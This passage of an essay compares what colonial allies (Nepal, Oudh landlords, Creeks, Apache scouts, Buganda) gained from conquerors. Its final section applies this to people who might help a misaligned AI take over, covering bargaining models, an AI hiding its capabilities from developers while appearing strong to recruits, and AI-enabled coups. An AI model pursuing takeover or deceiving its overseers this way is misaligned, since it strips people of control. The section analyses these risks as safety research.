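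Nepal had to persuade the British to accept its help. Its prime minister, Jang Bahadur, offered troops at the start of the revolt, according to *Dual Diplomacy of Nepal in the Indian National Movement of 1857* (Kafle, Ghimire and KC, 2024). Canning was reluctant because accepting would reveal British weakness. One official wrote in June that if the British could not manage without Gurkhas, it was time to leave. The British changed their minds as their position worsened, and by Kafle and colleagues' count Nepal sent 23,000 men between July and December.

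Most of Jang Bahadur's nobles preferred the rebels, but he backed the British, as much for safety as for a reward. He expected the British to recover within six months and thought that Nepal would lose its independence within a few years if it opposed them.

But Nepal also took in defeated rebels, including the queen mother of Oudh. In February 1859 a Nepalese officer listed 1,160 refugees who had just crossed a river into the country with 16 cannon and seven elephants. British officials complained repeatedly that nobody was arresting them. Kafle and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate policy of helping both sides. The difficulty of policing a malarial border forest may partly explain the lack of arrests, but Jang Bahadur was clearly not doing everything the British asked.

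In 1860 the British returned a long strip of western lowland that Nepal had lost in 1816 and that remains part of Nepal today. The Company had given the strip to Oudh, which no longer existed as a state, so the British gave up little by returning it. They wanted Gurkha recruits, but Jang Bahadur discouraged his people from enlisting in the Indian army. British recruiters had to work discreetly until a later prime minister opened the country to them in the mid-1880s. Although the British could disband or replace a Gurkha regiment, they needed the Nepali government's permission to recruit openly in the hills.

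### The landlords of Oudh

The great landlords of Oudh, the *taluqdars*, did even better, although most of them had fought against the British. They had held 67 per cent of the villages before the Company annexed the kingdom in 1856. Company officials then recognised many village occupiers as owners, which cut the landlords' share to 38 per cent.

In March 1858 Canning announced that he was confiscating almost all the land in Oudh, sparing only a few loyal owners. This made him many new enemies at first, but it also gave him the estates of the taluqdars (landlords) to bargain with. He offered the estates back, at roughly their 1856 size, to taluqdars who submitted, surrendered their cannon and pulled down their forts. By 1859 most had accepted.

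Canning reasoned that favouring the villagers had not secured their loyalty, since they had gained from the settlement of 1856 and then followed their old landlords into the revolt. The British rewarded the landlords instead, because they could bring their tenants with them, and the villagers lost the rights they had just won. The historian Thomas Metcalf sees the decision as part of a wider turn after 1857, away from reforming Indian society and towards preserving its upper ranks.

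Laws of the 1860s and 1870s confirmed the taluqdars' titles and helped indebted estates stay intact. The bargain also limited what British officials could do. In the mid-1860s the viceroy, Sir John Lawrence, wanted to protect tenants from eviction. The taluqdars cited the grants Canning had given them, and the resulting act of 1868 protected only a tiny minority of cultivators. When peasants in Oudh revolted against their landlords in 1920 and 1921, the government mostly supported the landlords but also gave tenants a little more security. The estates survived until the early 1950s, when independent India's elected politicians abolished them. These politicians had little to fear from the taluqdars, who had far fewer votes than the tenants.

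### Land and pensions in the Punjab

By 1914 about half the Indian army came from the Punjab, a province with less than a tenth of India's people. The government had begun irrigating the province's dry western plains in the 1880s, and it reserved some of the new farmland for soldiers and pensioners. The historian Imran Ali argues that such grants helped bind the Punjab's peasantry to British rule. But landlords also received large grants, often for supplying horses or recruits, and low-caste labourers received hardly any land.

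Military service also gave families a regular income. According to Rajit Mazumder's study of the army and the Punjab, in some districts soldiers' pay and pensions brought in more than the government collected in land tax. This income made Punjabis dependent on the army, but it also made commanders sensitive to unrest in the villages.

The soldiers' villages sometimes changed British policy. In 1900 the government largely stopped moneylenders from acquiring peasants' land, partly because it feared discontent in the districts that supplied its recruits. In 1907 the provincial government tried to tighten its control over the new irrigated farms, including who could inherit them. Settlers held angry protest meetings, which some army pensioners attended, and officials worried that the anger would spread to the regiments. The fear that Punjabi soldiers might refuse orders was enough to make the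 viceroy, Lord Minto, veto the bill.

This influence was strongest on matters that affected soldiers' farms and did little to protect other Punjabis from violence. The province supplied several hundred thousand men in the First World War, some of them under heavy pressure from local officials. In April 1919 General Reginald Dyer ordered Gurkhas and other Indian Army soldiers to fire on an unarmed crowd in the Punjabi city of Amritsar. The troops obeyed, as Wood would have hoped, and by the official count killed 379 people.

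Eleven years later, in Peshawar, Hindu soldiers from the Himalayan foothills, serving in the Royal Garhwal Rifles, refused orders to deal with a mostly Muslim crowd. The authorities withdrew from the city for more than a week and imprisoned the leaders of the refusal. Differences of religion and region made a joint refusal less likely but did not guarantee that soldiers would shoot people from other groups.

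### Indian forces and the end of British rule

During the Second World War the Indian Army grew to more than two million men. The British had to recruit well beyond the "martial races" and commission thousands of Indian officers, so they gave up much of the system of 1859. The army stayed reliable for most of the war. When the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, launched a mass campaign in August 1942 to make the British leave, the government used more than fifty battalions to crush it.

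After the fall of Singapore in 1942, many captured Indian soldiers joined the Indian National Army, which fought beside the Japanese. In November 1945 the British put three of its officers on trial in Delhi's Red Fort for waging war against the king. One was Hindu, one Muslim and one Sikh, so the trial offended all three communities. The court convicted all three men and sentenced them to transportation for life. The commander-in-chief, Claude Auchinleck, cancelled that part of the sentence within days. He privately told senior officers that enforcing it would have risked chaos in the country and mutiny in the army.

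On 18 February 1946 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy at Bombay went on strike over poor food and pay and a commander who insulted them. Perhaps 20,000 men on dozens of ships and shore stations joined, and more than 200 people died in the riots that followed in the city. The sailors surrendered within a week. Congress and the Muslim League, the main Muslim party, had both urged them to, because neither wanted to inherit armed forces that chose which orders to obey.

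Several historians believe such events hastened the British departure. R. C. Majumdar gave the Indian National Army and the naval mutiny a large share of the credit. Writers who agree often cite a conversation in which Clement Attlee, prime minister in 1947, supposedly said that the loss of the forces' loyalty had mattered most and Gandhi's influence very little. The evidence for this remark is poor, because the Indian judge who reported it wrote it down some twenty years after he heard it. In his history of the Indian National Army, Peter Ward Fay argues more carefully that the trials led the British to doubt the army they relied on. Sumit Sarkar stresses the popular unrest of that winter, of which the naval mutiny was only a part.

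Other historians identify different main causes. Bipan Chandra argued that decades of nationalist campaigning had already eroded British authority, including among the Raj's own officials and soldiers. He also pointed out that the cabinet decided in January 1946, before the sailors struck, to send ministers to negotiate. B. R. Tomlinson emphasises economics. India had become less valuable to British trade, and by the end of the war Britain owed it more than a billion pounds. R. J. Moore focuses on the Labour government's search for a way to transfer power. Marston, in *The Indian Army and the End of the Raj*, stresses that the army never collapsed as an institution, even during the violence of partition in 1947.

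Marston's finding is compatible with Fay's, because an army can stay disciplined while its commanders doubt that it would put down another national revolt. Auchinleck's explanation of the Red Fort sentences is good evidence that he had such doubts. Ministers could not easily replace Indian troops with British ones, who wanted to go home. In January 1946 thousands of Royal Air Force men in India and elsewhere went on strike because demobilisation was too slow.

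Chandra's dates make it very unlikely that the naval mutiny caused the British decision to leave, since Labour had come to office in 1945 committed to Indian self-government. The British had held India by force in 1942, but by 1946 nobody in charge wanted to find out whether they still could. Their doubts about the army probably affected how soon they left and how little they tried to control the terms.

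The men who had created those doubts gained little from them. India and Pakistan built their armies from the regiments that had stayed loyal to the British. Jawaharlal Nehru had appeared for the defence at the Red Fort trials, but after he became India's first prime minister, his government did not take Indian National Army soldiers back into the service.

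## What happened when allies had a rival power to turn to, or were no longer needed

The Indian prisoners who joined the Japanese in 1942 turned to a rival power that lost the war. Until 1760 the Native nations around the Great Lakes of North America could play two empires off against each other. The Creeks and Apaches who later fought for the United States had only one power to serve and one enemy to fight, and they fared badly once the United States thought it could manage without them. In East Africa the chiefs of Buganda helped the British conquer their neighbours and kept most of their reward for more than sixty years.

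### The Great Lakes after the French defeat

France had few settlers around the Great Lakes and relied on the Native nations there for furs and for soldiers against the British. Every year it gave them gunpowder, cloth and other presents. Macmillan's *The American Promise* explains that such gifts expressed honour and created obligations. Hunters who had used muskets for generations also needed the powder to feed their families.

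Competition with France led the British to make concessions too. The Lenape of the Ohio country had been raiding the British frontier on the French side since 1755. At Easton, Pennsylvania, in October 1758, British negotiators promised to keep settlers out of the land beyond the Allegheny Mountains, and the Ohio nations made peace. The next month the French, now short of allies, blew up Fort Duquesne as a British army approached. The British built the much larger Fort Pitt beside the ruins and stayed. Their promise had the usual commitment problem. They had made it to get the French out, and they had less reason to keep it once the French were gone.

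General Jeffery Amherst, the British commander, regarded presents as bribes. After Montreal surrendered in 1760, there was no French governor to outbid him, so he cut the presents and restricted the supply of gunpowder. Minavavana, an Ojibwa chief, told an English trader that the British had conquered the French but not his people, and that their king had "never sent us any presents".

In May 1763 Pontiac, an Ottawa leader, besieged Detroit, and other nations attacked British posts across the region. The Lenape cut off Fort Pitt for several months, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *The Lenape Origins of an Independent America* (2020). The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Pontiac's War* lists nine captured forts and some 2,500 white dead. That death toll is probably too high, because it appears to combine the army's loss of about 450 men with the usual figure of 2,000 settlers,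 which comes from an estimate by the trader George Croghan that included captives. Neither Detroit nor Fort Pitt fell. In October a French officer in Illinois wrote to Pontiac that France had made peace and would send no help, and Pontiac gave up the siege.

Britain made concessions anyway. According to American Heritage's *Pontiac's War*, after the crown recalled Amherst, his successor, Thomas Gage, took the advice of Sir William Johnson, the superintendent of Indian affairs, who thought diplomacy was cheaper than war. Johnson handed out presents lavishly and signed several peace treaties between 1764 and 1766. He and Gage also secretly agreed not to apply British law to the Great Lakes nations. The British got their forts back, but Pontiac told Johnson in 1766 that his people would expect "proper returns" for letting them stay.

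Britain stopped giving presents because the French were gone. Many of Pontiac's followers had hoped the French would return. Britain resumed the presents although the French were still gone, because the war had been expensive and small garrisons in the forest could not survive among hostile neighbours. It kept 10,000 troops in North America after 1763, according to Lumen Learning, but they had to cover everything from Canada to Florida.

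The limit on settlement held up far less well than the presents. The Royal Proclamation of October 1763 closed the land west of the Appalachians to settlers and banned private purchases of Native land. Ministers had been considering such a line before they heard of Pontiac's attacks, so the war only hastened the policy. George Washington privately called the proclamation "a temporary expedient to quiet the minds of the Indians" and had an agent look for good land beyond the line. In 1768 Johnson himself bought a vast area south of the Ohio River from the Iroquois, who did not live there, without the agreement of the Shawnee, who hunted there. The army abandoned Fort Pitt in 1772 to save money, and by the American Revolution tens of thousands of colonists lived beyond the mountains.

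Johnson could deliver a present himself, but to keep the promise about land, the government in London had to restrain thousands of its own subjects. It lacked the troops to do this and had little wish to pay for them.

After American independence, the Great Lakes nations again had two rival powers to deal with, Britain and the United States. Britain kept Detroit and other posts on American soil until 1796 and supplied the Native people around them, whose help it might need to defend Canada. Richard White's *The Middle Ground*, the standard history of this diplomacy, ends in 1815, when Britain and the United States had made peace and neither needed Native allies against the other. Within a generation the United States had pushed many of these nations west of the Mississippi.

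### The Creeks who fought beside Jackson

The Creeks lived in what are now Georgia and Alabama. In 1813 a civil war broke out between the Red Sticks, who wanted to resist American expansion, and the Creek National Council, which sided with the United States. The Red Sticks then attacked Fort Mims, near Mobile, and killed several hundred people.

*The Creek War 1813-1814* (Blackmon, 2014) reports that 300 allied Creeks marched with a Georgian army in January 1814, and that others carried messages between American forces that had been unable to coordinate their attacks. In March, General Andrew Jackson attacked the main Red Stick stronghold, at Horseshoe Bend, with about 2,900 Americans, 500 Cherokees and 100 Creeks. His cannon fired at the stronghold's log wall for two hours but did little damage. Cherokees swam the river behind the Red Sticks and took their canoes. Allied Creeks and American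 volunteers followed, burned the village and advanced on the wall from the rear. Jackson then ordered his infantry to storm the wall. Only about 200 of the 1,000 defenders escaped.

On 23 April General Thomas Pinckney, Jackson's superior, set out the peace terms in a letter. The United States would keep enough conquered land to pay for the war and to compensate the victims of the Red Sticks, including friendly Creeks. Pinckney promised that the government would remember the allies' fidelity, respect their claims in the ceded land, and reward the chiefs who had fought best. The Senate Committee on Indian Affairs reprinted his letter in 1850 because the allies were still trying to collect what he had promised.

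By August Jackson had replaced Pinckney as negotiator. He demanded about half of all Creek territory, including land belonging to towns that had fought on his side. Braund's *Summer 1814* puts the cession at nearly 22 million acres, and Blackmon puts it at 23 million. The Senate committee's figure of 14 to 15 million is much too low. When the allies objected that only a faction had attacked Americans, Jackson replied that they were responsible for failing to prevent it. Some 36 Creeks signed what the treaty called a capitulation, and most appear to have been Jackson's allies. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Treaty of Fort Jackson* mentions only one reported Red Stick leader among them.

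Big Warrior, a leading chief of the Upper Creeks, had tried to remind Jackson that he might still need help. According to an early biography, *Life of Gen. Jackson*, he argued that the demand was premature because the Red Sticks had only fled and could return. The council voted against the treaty but gave in after about a week, with Jackson's army still in their country and many of their people starving.

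The allied Creeks could have turned to Britain. A British expedition reached the Gulf coast within days of the signing of the Treaty of Fort Jackson, and British messengers had been courting Big Warrior. According to a letter quoted in Alabama Heritage's *Fall 1814*, he answered that the British had broken too many promises and would have to prove they were sincere before he listened to them. A rival's offer strengthens an ally's bargaining position only if the ally can believe it. The treaty, reproduced on Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Treaty of Fort Jackson, 1814*, also prohibited the Creeks from having any dealings with British or Spanish posts.

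In the Treaty of Ghent, which ended its war with the United States in December 1814, Britain obtained a clause restoring to Native nations what they had held in 1811. Big Warrior's followers hoped to recover their land, according to Alabama Heritage's *Winter 1815*, although Britain had wanted the clause for its own allies, who had fought on the other side. The United States ignored it, and Britain did not go back to war over it.

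The allied Creeks received very little for their service:

- Friendly Creeks with homes in the ceded area could keep one square mile each for as long as their families lived there. The Encyclopedia of Alabama counts 30 such grants, or 19,200 acres. The friendly towns claimed nearly nine million.
- Owners of property that the Red Sticks had destroyed claimed about $300,000, which the chiefs cut to $195,417.90. In 1817 Congress paid $85,000, relying on an estimate that a federal agent had made while many of the claimants were away hunting. Most people got two-fifths of what the chiefs had approved. A congressional committee refused to pay more in 1824.
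- In 1962 a federal commission awarded the Creeks $3,913,000 for the friendly towns' land, according to the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Four Million Dollar Award Payment to Creek Indians Proposed by Interior* (1967). That was about 44 cents an acre, and it came 148 years late.

The treaty also guaranteed the Creeks' remaining land. In 1817 the War Department assured them in a letter, quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Doc. 222*, that this "is your land". After another treaty in 1826 they had about 5.2 million acres, according to Durfee, a federal claims judge. Ten years later the government moved most of them west.

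The Cherokees, who had supplied five times as many men as the allied Creeks at Horseshoe Bend, did a little better. Jackson had taken some of their land too, and in March 1816 the government returned four million acres. By that autumn Jackson had negotiated the sale of much of it.

### The Apache scouts

In May 1885 Geronimo and a small group of Chiricahua Apaches fled their reservation in Arizona and went to war. Most of the Chiricahuas stayed behind, and 60 of the 80 men among them enlisted as army scouts under a chief named Chatto, according to HistoryNet. General George Crook believed that only Apaches could find other Apaches in the mountains. His successor, Nelson Miles, preferred regular soldiers, but he still needed two Chiricahuas, Martine and Kayihtah, to walk into Geronimo's camp and persuade him to talk.

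Geronimo surrendered in early September 1886, and the army sent him to Florida as a prisoner, along with the Chiricahuas who had stayed at peace, including the scouts. Calloway (1991), in *The Vermont Secretary and the Apache POWs*, counts 498 deportees between March and November, 399 of them women and children. Some of the scouts were still in uniform and on the payroll, and Martine and Kayihtah were deported with them.

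The government decided on the deportation in August, while Geronimo was still free, according to telegrams that Secretary of War Redfield Proctor sent the Senate in 1890 in his *Letter from the Secretary of War*. That is slightly earlier than True West, a history magazine, suggests when it explains that President Grover Cleveland and General Philip Sheridan, the army's commander, had "no further use for the scouts".

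On 7 July Miles had proposed moving the peaceful Chiricahuas out of Arizona with their consent. He wanted to give each family $300 worth of tools and livestock in the first year, because people forced from their homes often went to war. He sent Chatto and a dozen others to Washington to discuss it. On 30 July Sheridan suggested arresting all the men on the reservation instead, along with the delegates. Miles objected that the Apaches would see this as bad faith, that other nations would stop sending delegates, and that Geronimo's men would expect worse treatment and fight to the death.

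On 20 August Miles reported that the officer in charge of the reservation could move everyone "without difficulty". The secretary of war wrote that President Cleveland had hesitated only because a few Apaches might escape and start fighting. Within a week Cleveland ordered the removal. Miles had been willing to pay $300 a family for consent, but the government dropped the payment when it learned that it did not need consent. At about the same time, Martine and Kayihtah were climbing to Geronimo's camp.

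Miles's warning about bad faith was reasonable, but the United States did not suffer for ignoring it. A reputation for keeping promises is most useful to a power that expects to make many more. By 1886 the army had few Native wars left to fight, while removing the Apaches would please Arizona's settlers and, by Miles's estimate, save at least $300,000 a year.

The army put most of the Chiricahuas in Fort Marion, an old Spanish fort in Florida whose commander had said he had room for 75 more people. By late 1889, after the army had moved them to a damp barracks in Alabama, 119 of the 498 Chiricahuas had died. The government had also sent 112 children to a boarding school in Pennsylvania, where 37 of them died of tuberculosis. Chatto, who had been honored in Washington just before his arrest, asked Crook why the president had given him a medal to wear in jail.

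Crook protested bitterly, and so did the Indian Rights Association, a reform group. Their pressure led to the move to Alabama, but a resolution in Congress to resettle the Apaches in what later became Oklahoma failed after Crook died in March 1890. Settlers in Arizona opposed it, and they had a delegate in Congress. The Chiricahuas went to Oklahoma in 1894, still as prisoners, and the government did not free them until 1913.

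### Buganda and the Agreement of 1900

Buganda was a kingdom on the northern shore of Lake Victoria, and Bunyoro, to its north-west, was its old rival. According to the Leeds University article *Combining old values with new*, British explorers had heard that the people of Bunyoro were violent and backward, so Britain saw Buganda as the obvious ally. Britain made Buganda a protectorate in 1894.

Thousands of soldiers from Buganda had already joined the British invasion of Bunyoro, alongside a few hundred Sudanese troops. In 1897 Buganda's king, Mwanga, rebelled, and then the Sudanese troops mutinied over poor pay and constant marching. Most of Buganda's leading chiefs, under the chief minister, Apolo Kagwa, fought for the British against both the king and the mutineers. Without these chiefs, the British might well have lost the country. In 1899 British and Buganda forces captured Mwanga and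 Kabalega, the king of Bunyoro.

That December Sir Harry Johnston arrived to make a permanent settlement and cut its cost. The new king was a small child, so Johnston had to deal with the chiefs. According to The Citizen Report's *The 1900 Buganda Agreement* (2022), the chiefs questioned him closely about every part of his proposals and forced him to drop his demand that the crown take all uncultivated land.

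The agreement of March 1900 estimated Buganda's area at 19,600 square miles. It gave the crown 10,500 square miles of forest and waste, and gave a thousand chiefs and other landowners about 8,000, with further estates for the royal family and senior officials. The crown got more than half, but the chiefs picked their estates first and took the populated farmland. They were also protected if the estimate was too high, because a clause quoted in Daily Monitor's *How 1900 Buganda Agreement changed land ownership* took any shortfall out of the crown's share.

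Britain also recognised the king and his council of chiefs as Buganda's government, on condition that they stayed loyal. It promised not to impose new internal taxes on the Ganda without the agreement of the king, who had to follow the council's majority. Tlaxcala petitioned for more than a century but never obtained similar terms.

Johnston could not simply take this back once the fighting was over, because the British had very few officials in Uganda and needed the chiefs to collect taxes and run the courts. The British also sent Ganda agents to govern other peoples, especially in the east. Cotton was another reason, because chiefs with new estates had their tenants plant it. Exports rose from £200 in 1905 to £52,000 in 1908, according to Country Studies' *The Colonial Era*. By 1915 they were worth around £369,000, and Britain could stop subsidising the protectorate. The chiefs had no rival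 empire to turn to, since Germany had given up its claims there in 1890, but they had bargaining power because nobody else could run the country so cheaply.

Britain gave Buganda a large piece of Bunyoro's territory, later known as the Lost Counties, as part of its reward. According to Pulford's *Casualty of Empire*, which argues Bunyoro's case, two British officials, Forster and Pulteney, resigned over the allocation of land there. In 1907 chiefs in what remained of Bunyoro refused to work under Ganda agents, and the British deported the leaders. Decades after the transfer, the king of Bunyoro complained about the Lost Counties in his foreword to Dunbar's *A history of Bunyoro Kitara Kingdom*, adding that other parts of his country had gone to the Belgian Congo and to the separate kingdom of Toro.

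Ganda peasants became tenants on land their families had farmed for generations, and owed the new owners rent and a share of their crops. Clan heads who had lost ancestral land protested in the 1920s. By then the British had more officials of their own and worried that heavy rents would discourage cotton growers. Kagwa resigned in 1926 after a quarrel with a junior British officer whom he could once have ignored. The landlords kept their estates, but in 1928 the government got the council of chiefs to pass a law that fixed rents and made it hard to evict tenants.

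Buganda's political privileges lasted longer. In 1953 the governor, Sir Andrew Cohen, deported King Mutesa II for refusing to cooperate with plans for a united Uganda, citing the loyalty clause. The Ganda protested, a court found the following year that the British had misused the clause, and Mutesa returned in 1955. At independence in 1962 Buganda still had its own government. Two of the Lost Counties voted to rejoin Bunyoro in 1964. In May 1966 Milton Obote, who had gone from prime minister to president the month before, sent the army to storm Mutesa's palace. The constitution of 1967 abolished the kingdoms. Like the Indian princes, the Ganda elite lost its privileges to a post-independence government that had not relied on its help for conquest.

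### Why some allies could limit a conqueror

The Great Lakes nations after 1763 and the chiefs of Buganda both restrained the British to some extent without a rival empire to turn to. The British still had to deal with them every year, to keep a fort supplied or to collect a tax. Allies could get more for their support when empires competed, as at Easton, but promises made under that pressure lasted about as long as the competition did.

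What the conqueror wanted also mattered. Jackson wanted the Creeks' land, and Arizona's settlers wanted the Apaches gone, so even a loyal ally was an obstacle once the war was over. Uganda had few white settlers, and the British there wanted cotton and taxes, which they could get only from people who stayed and worked. The fur trade had likewise needed Native hunters, but the settlement line failed in the Ohio country, where colonists wanted farms. The conqueror's aims probably explain more than how well an ally fought, because the scouts who found Geronimo did everything the army asked of them.

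These four cases could have been picked to fit the theory, particularly those of the Creeks and the scouts, whose stories are famous because they are so outrageous. The Crow and the Pawnee fit it less neatly. Both scouted for the US army against the Lakota in the 1870s. The Pawnee lost their reservation in Nebraska and moved to Indian Territory, while the Crow kept a much reduced one in their own part of Montana, where they still live. The army stopped needing both at about the same time, so that alone cannot explain why their outcomes differed.

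Comparisons within a single case are harder to skew by picking examples. Within about five years, Britain cut its presents to the Great Lakes nations when France lost and restored them after a costly war. The U.S. government's offer to the Chiricahuas collapsed in seven weeks, though their record of service had not changed. In Uganda, Johnston also made an agreement in 1900 with the ruler of Toro, who had been much less useful to the British than the Ganda. Global Black History's *The Buganda Agreement of 1900 & Land Tenure in the Protectorates* describes the terms outside Buganda as less generous. These comparisons suggest that an ally's terms depend on what the conqueror needs from the ally at the time. They don't show how often conquerors betray their allies. Measuring that would take a list of all the peoples who ever helped a conqueror, including those who left no treaty or petition.

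## What human collaborators could extract from an AI

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo used the conquistadors to argue that an AI would not need overwhelming power to take over the world. He was then at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence. Besides Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, he discussed Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in about seven years. Kokotajlo wrote that small forces with somewhat better technology and more experience of such ventures beat opponents with far more people and money.

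All three conquerors relied on local allies, and Kokotajlo thought an AI might do the same. He imagined humans fighting "humans-with-AI-advisers" rather than robots, with the advisers ending up as the real rulers. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings in more allies for the next battle. An AI that took over this way would need people to run its machines, sign its contracts, argue for it in public and perhaps fight for it.

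He covers the allies' later fate in a single sentence of his essay, writing that the Spaniards "would betray their native allies" and break the treaties they had signed.

### Whether the Spaniards betrayed Tlaxcala

Kokotajlo's critics mostly complained that he had underrated disease. He added a caveat about times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. A few readers discussed the allies instead. One suggested that the exploitation was mutual, since the Tlaxcalans used the Spaniards to destroy Tenochtitlan and then lost the power struggle that followed. Another doubted that the allies had feared so small a group of outsiders in the long run. Kokotajlo found this puzzling, because anyone fearsome enough to be a useful ally should also look like a dangerous enemy. A commenter on his talk pointed out that the Spaniards ruled through local elites for years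 after the conquest and gave Tlaxcala a favoured status.

The Tlaxcalan record supports that commenter more than it supports the essay. Kokotajlo writes that Cortés took shelter in a city that was thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs, but the Aztecs had never ruled Tlaxcala. No signed treaty with Tlaxcala survives, and it is uncertain what Cortés promised. Treasury officials ignored Tlaxcala's exemption from tribute, but the province went on governing itself for 270 years. It is fair to say that the friendly Creeks, the Apache scouts and the Tlaxcalans whom Nuño de Guzmán enslaved were "betrayed", but the word is too strong for Tlaxcala as a whole. It also suggests that someone decided to betray the province, and nobody in particular seems to have done so.

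An AI's collaborators could lose their reward in the same undramatic way. The AI that made them a promise might hand its work to a newer system, or somebody might retrain it. Like a treasury official in Mexico City who had never met Cortés, the new or retrained system would be able to keep the promise but would have no particular reason to.

### The price of help when the AI is already strong

In the original worked example, Cortés expected 20 of the 100 units if he attacked alone, and he had to give his ally 45. Suppose a misaligned AI would succeed four times out of five without human help, so it expects 80. Its possible collaborators still expect 10 if they refuse. Working together adds only 100 − 80 − 10 = 10, and an even split of that gain gives the collaborators 15 in total.

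| Situation | AI without these collaborators | Collaborators without the AI | Surplus | Collaborators' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI, in Cortés's position | 20 | 10 | 70 | 45 |
| Strong AI, one possible group | 80 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Strong AI, people who refuse get nothing | 80 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Strong AI, several competing groups | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The third row may be more realistic than the second. If the AI is likely to win anyway, people who refuse to help will probably have to live under it. In the last row, competition reduces what the collaborators get to their fallback, as it did in the original example.

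*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) analyzes a similar bargain for humanity as a whole. Mohseni asks whether people could stay better off than they were before AI if the AI cared nothing for them. The answer depends on what he calls the AI's independence, the fraction of its output it could produce without human help. An AI with an independence of 0.8 gains a fifth of its output from cooperation, so it will give people at most a fifth of the available resources. The same limit applies in the worked example, where the AI would never give more than 100 − 80 = 20.

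The AI's raw capability does not affect this calculation. If the AI becomes ten times as productive, its gain from human help and its output without that help both grow tenfold, so their ratio stays the same. People therefore lose bargaining power when the AI no longer needs their help, which may or may not happen as soon as it outperforms them.

In Mohseni's formulas, if AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of them to live as well as before. They could then be better off at an independence of 0.8, when the AI would give them at most a fifth of the world's resources, but not at 0.95, when it would give them at most a twentieth. Even at 0.8, they would have to bargain for more than a tenth. An AI with much stronger bargaining power would give them only what it took to keep them working, or what they could get without an agreement if that was higher.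 The Company treated its sepoys somewhat like this when it left their basic pay at 7 rupees for most of the nineteenth century.

Human labour also becomes easier to replace once AI systems can do the same work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that a human expert takes years to train and cannot be copied, while an AI system can be copied for the cost of the computers it runs on. Once one AI system learns to do a collaborator's job, every copy can do it. The British, by contrast, took decades to replace the high-caste men of the Bengal army because they had to find, enlist and train each Gurkha or Sikh separately.

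Copies of an AI still need chips and electricity, which people supply for now. But Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) estimates that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies, if each used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1. A collaborator who helped build data centres or robots would gradually reduce the AI's need for human help, as the Tlaxcalans reduced Cortés's need for them by fighting well.

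### How much human work AI still needs

Mohseni recommends tracking both what AI systems can do and how much of the labour, chips and power they use still depends on people. One rough measure of that dependence across the whole economy is the share of output paid to workers. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this share had stayed at around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century.

The overall share of work that needs humans is a poor measure of how much any one person could demand. Suppose nine out of ten code changes at an AI company still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure would count a change that needed one correction the same as a change that needed days of thought, and another engineer could usually have made the correction.

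The people who make chips, wire data centres and repair power lines may well be harder to replace than those who work at a computer. Salib and Goldstein (2026) write in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people are still far better than AI at most tasks that involve handling objects, such as folding laundry, but they don't expect this advantage to last very long.

Collaborators might not know how much the AI needed them. Nobody in Tlaxcala could tell how many Spaniards would follow the first few hundred, and an AI could hide its strength on purpose. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, then every such AI gains by appearing weaker, provided that hiding has little downside and such systems are not too common. This applies even to a well-aligned AI that wants to go on working. But an AI that wanted help while giving little in return would gain by looking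 strong, since recruits would settle for less if they thought it needed them less. It might try to look weak to its developers and strong to its recruits, and recruits who shared what they had seen with the developers could learn something from the difference.

### Rulers who no longer need soldiers or workers

Three works from 2025 examine what happens when the powerful can do without other people. Forethought notes that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and that all of these people can refuse. If AI systems loyal to one leader took over those jobs, the leader could seize power with few human supporters and then ignore strikes and civil disobedience. Afterwards the leader could replace everyone, "including their closest allies", with AI.

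Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that governments educated their people and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. A government that lives on oil revenue can be more independent of its citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) takes its title from the "resource curse", in which resource-rich states neglect their people because the money comes out of the ground. It predicts that powerful actors will lose their reason to invest in ordinary people once AI does the work.

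These arguments are mainly about human rulers and institutions, but they apply at least as well to an AI that has taken power. Indian soldiers could trouble the British because the British always needed some of them. In 1930, for example, the Royal Garhwal Rifles refused to act against a crowd at Peshawar. A machine would not refuse unless somebody had built it to. If the East India Company had owned such machines, it would have had little reason to raise anyone's pay.

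The oil comparison is less conclusive than it looks. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remains one. By 1793 the Spanish crown hardly needed Tlaxcala's help, but it still protected the province because old privileges were in writing and several officials wanted to uphold them. A ruler who stops needing people loses one strong reason to treat them well, but law, habit or rivalry among officials may preserve some of their privileges. An AI takeover would probably remove much of this protection, so these examples are more reassuring for people who live under existing governments than for those who help an AI overthrow them.

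Would-be dictators could end up as an AI's collaborators. Forethought warns that a coup carried out with secretly misaligned AI might succeed only until the AI seized power for itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* thought this quite likely, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. A general who replaced his soldiers with the AI's machines would give up the only force that could make the AI honour their agreement.

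### Whether collaborators could unite or turn elsewhere

The sepoys at least lived together in regiments. An AI's helpers might be scattered across several countries, each talking to it alone, without knowing who the others were or what they had asked for. The AI could negotiate with thousands of them at once and offer each the least they would accept. To act together, the helpers would first have to find one another, possibly through computer systems that the AI could watch.

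The AI might be divided too. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes two copies of a model, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book it to Copenhagen. Neither can easily tell whether the other is a partner or a competitor. Rival AI systems that both wanted human help would have to outbid each other, as Britain and France did around the Great Lakes. Mohseni finds that such competition raises the human share, but only up to the value of what people add. At an independence of 0.8, even a hundred competing AIs would offer no more than a fifth. Kokotajlo also expected AI systems to coordinate fairly well, and he noted that the conquistadors conquered empires while fighting among themselves.

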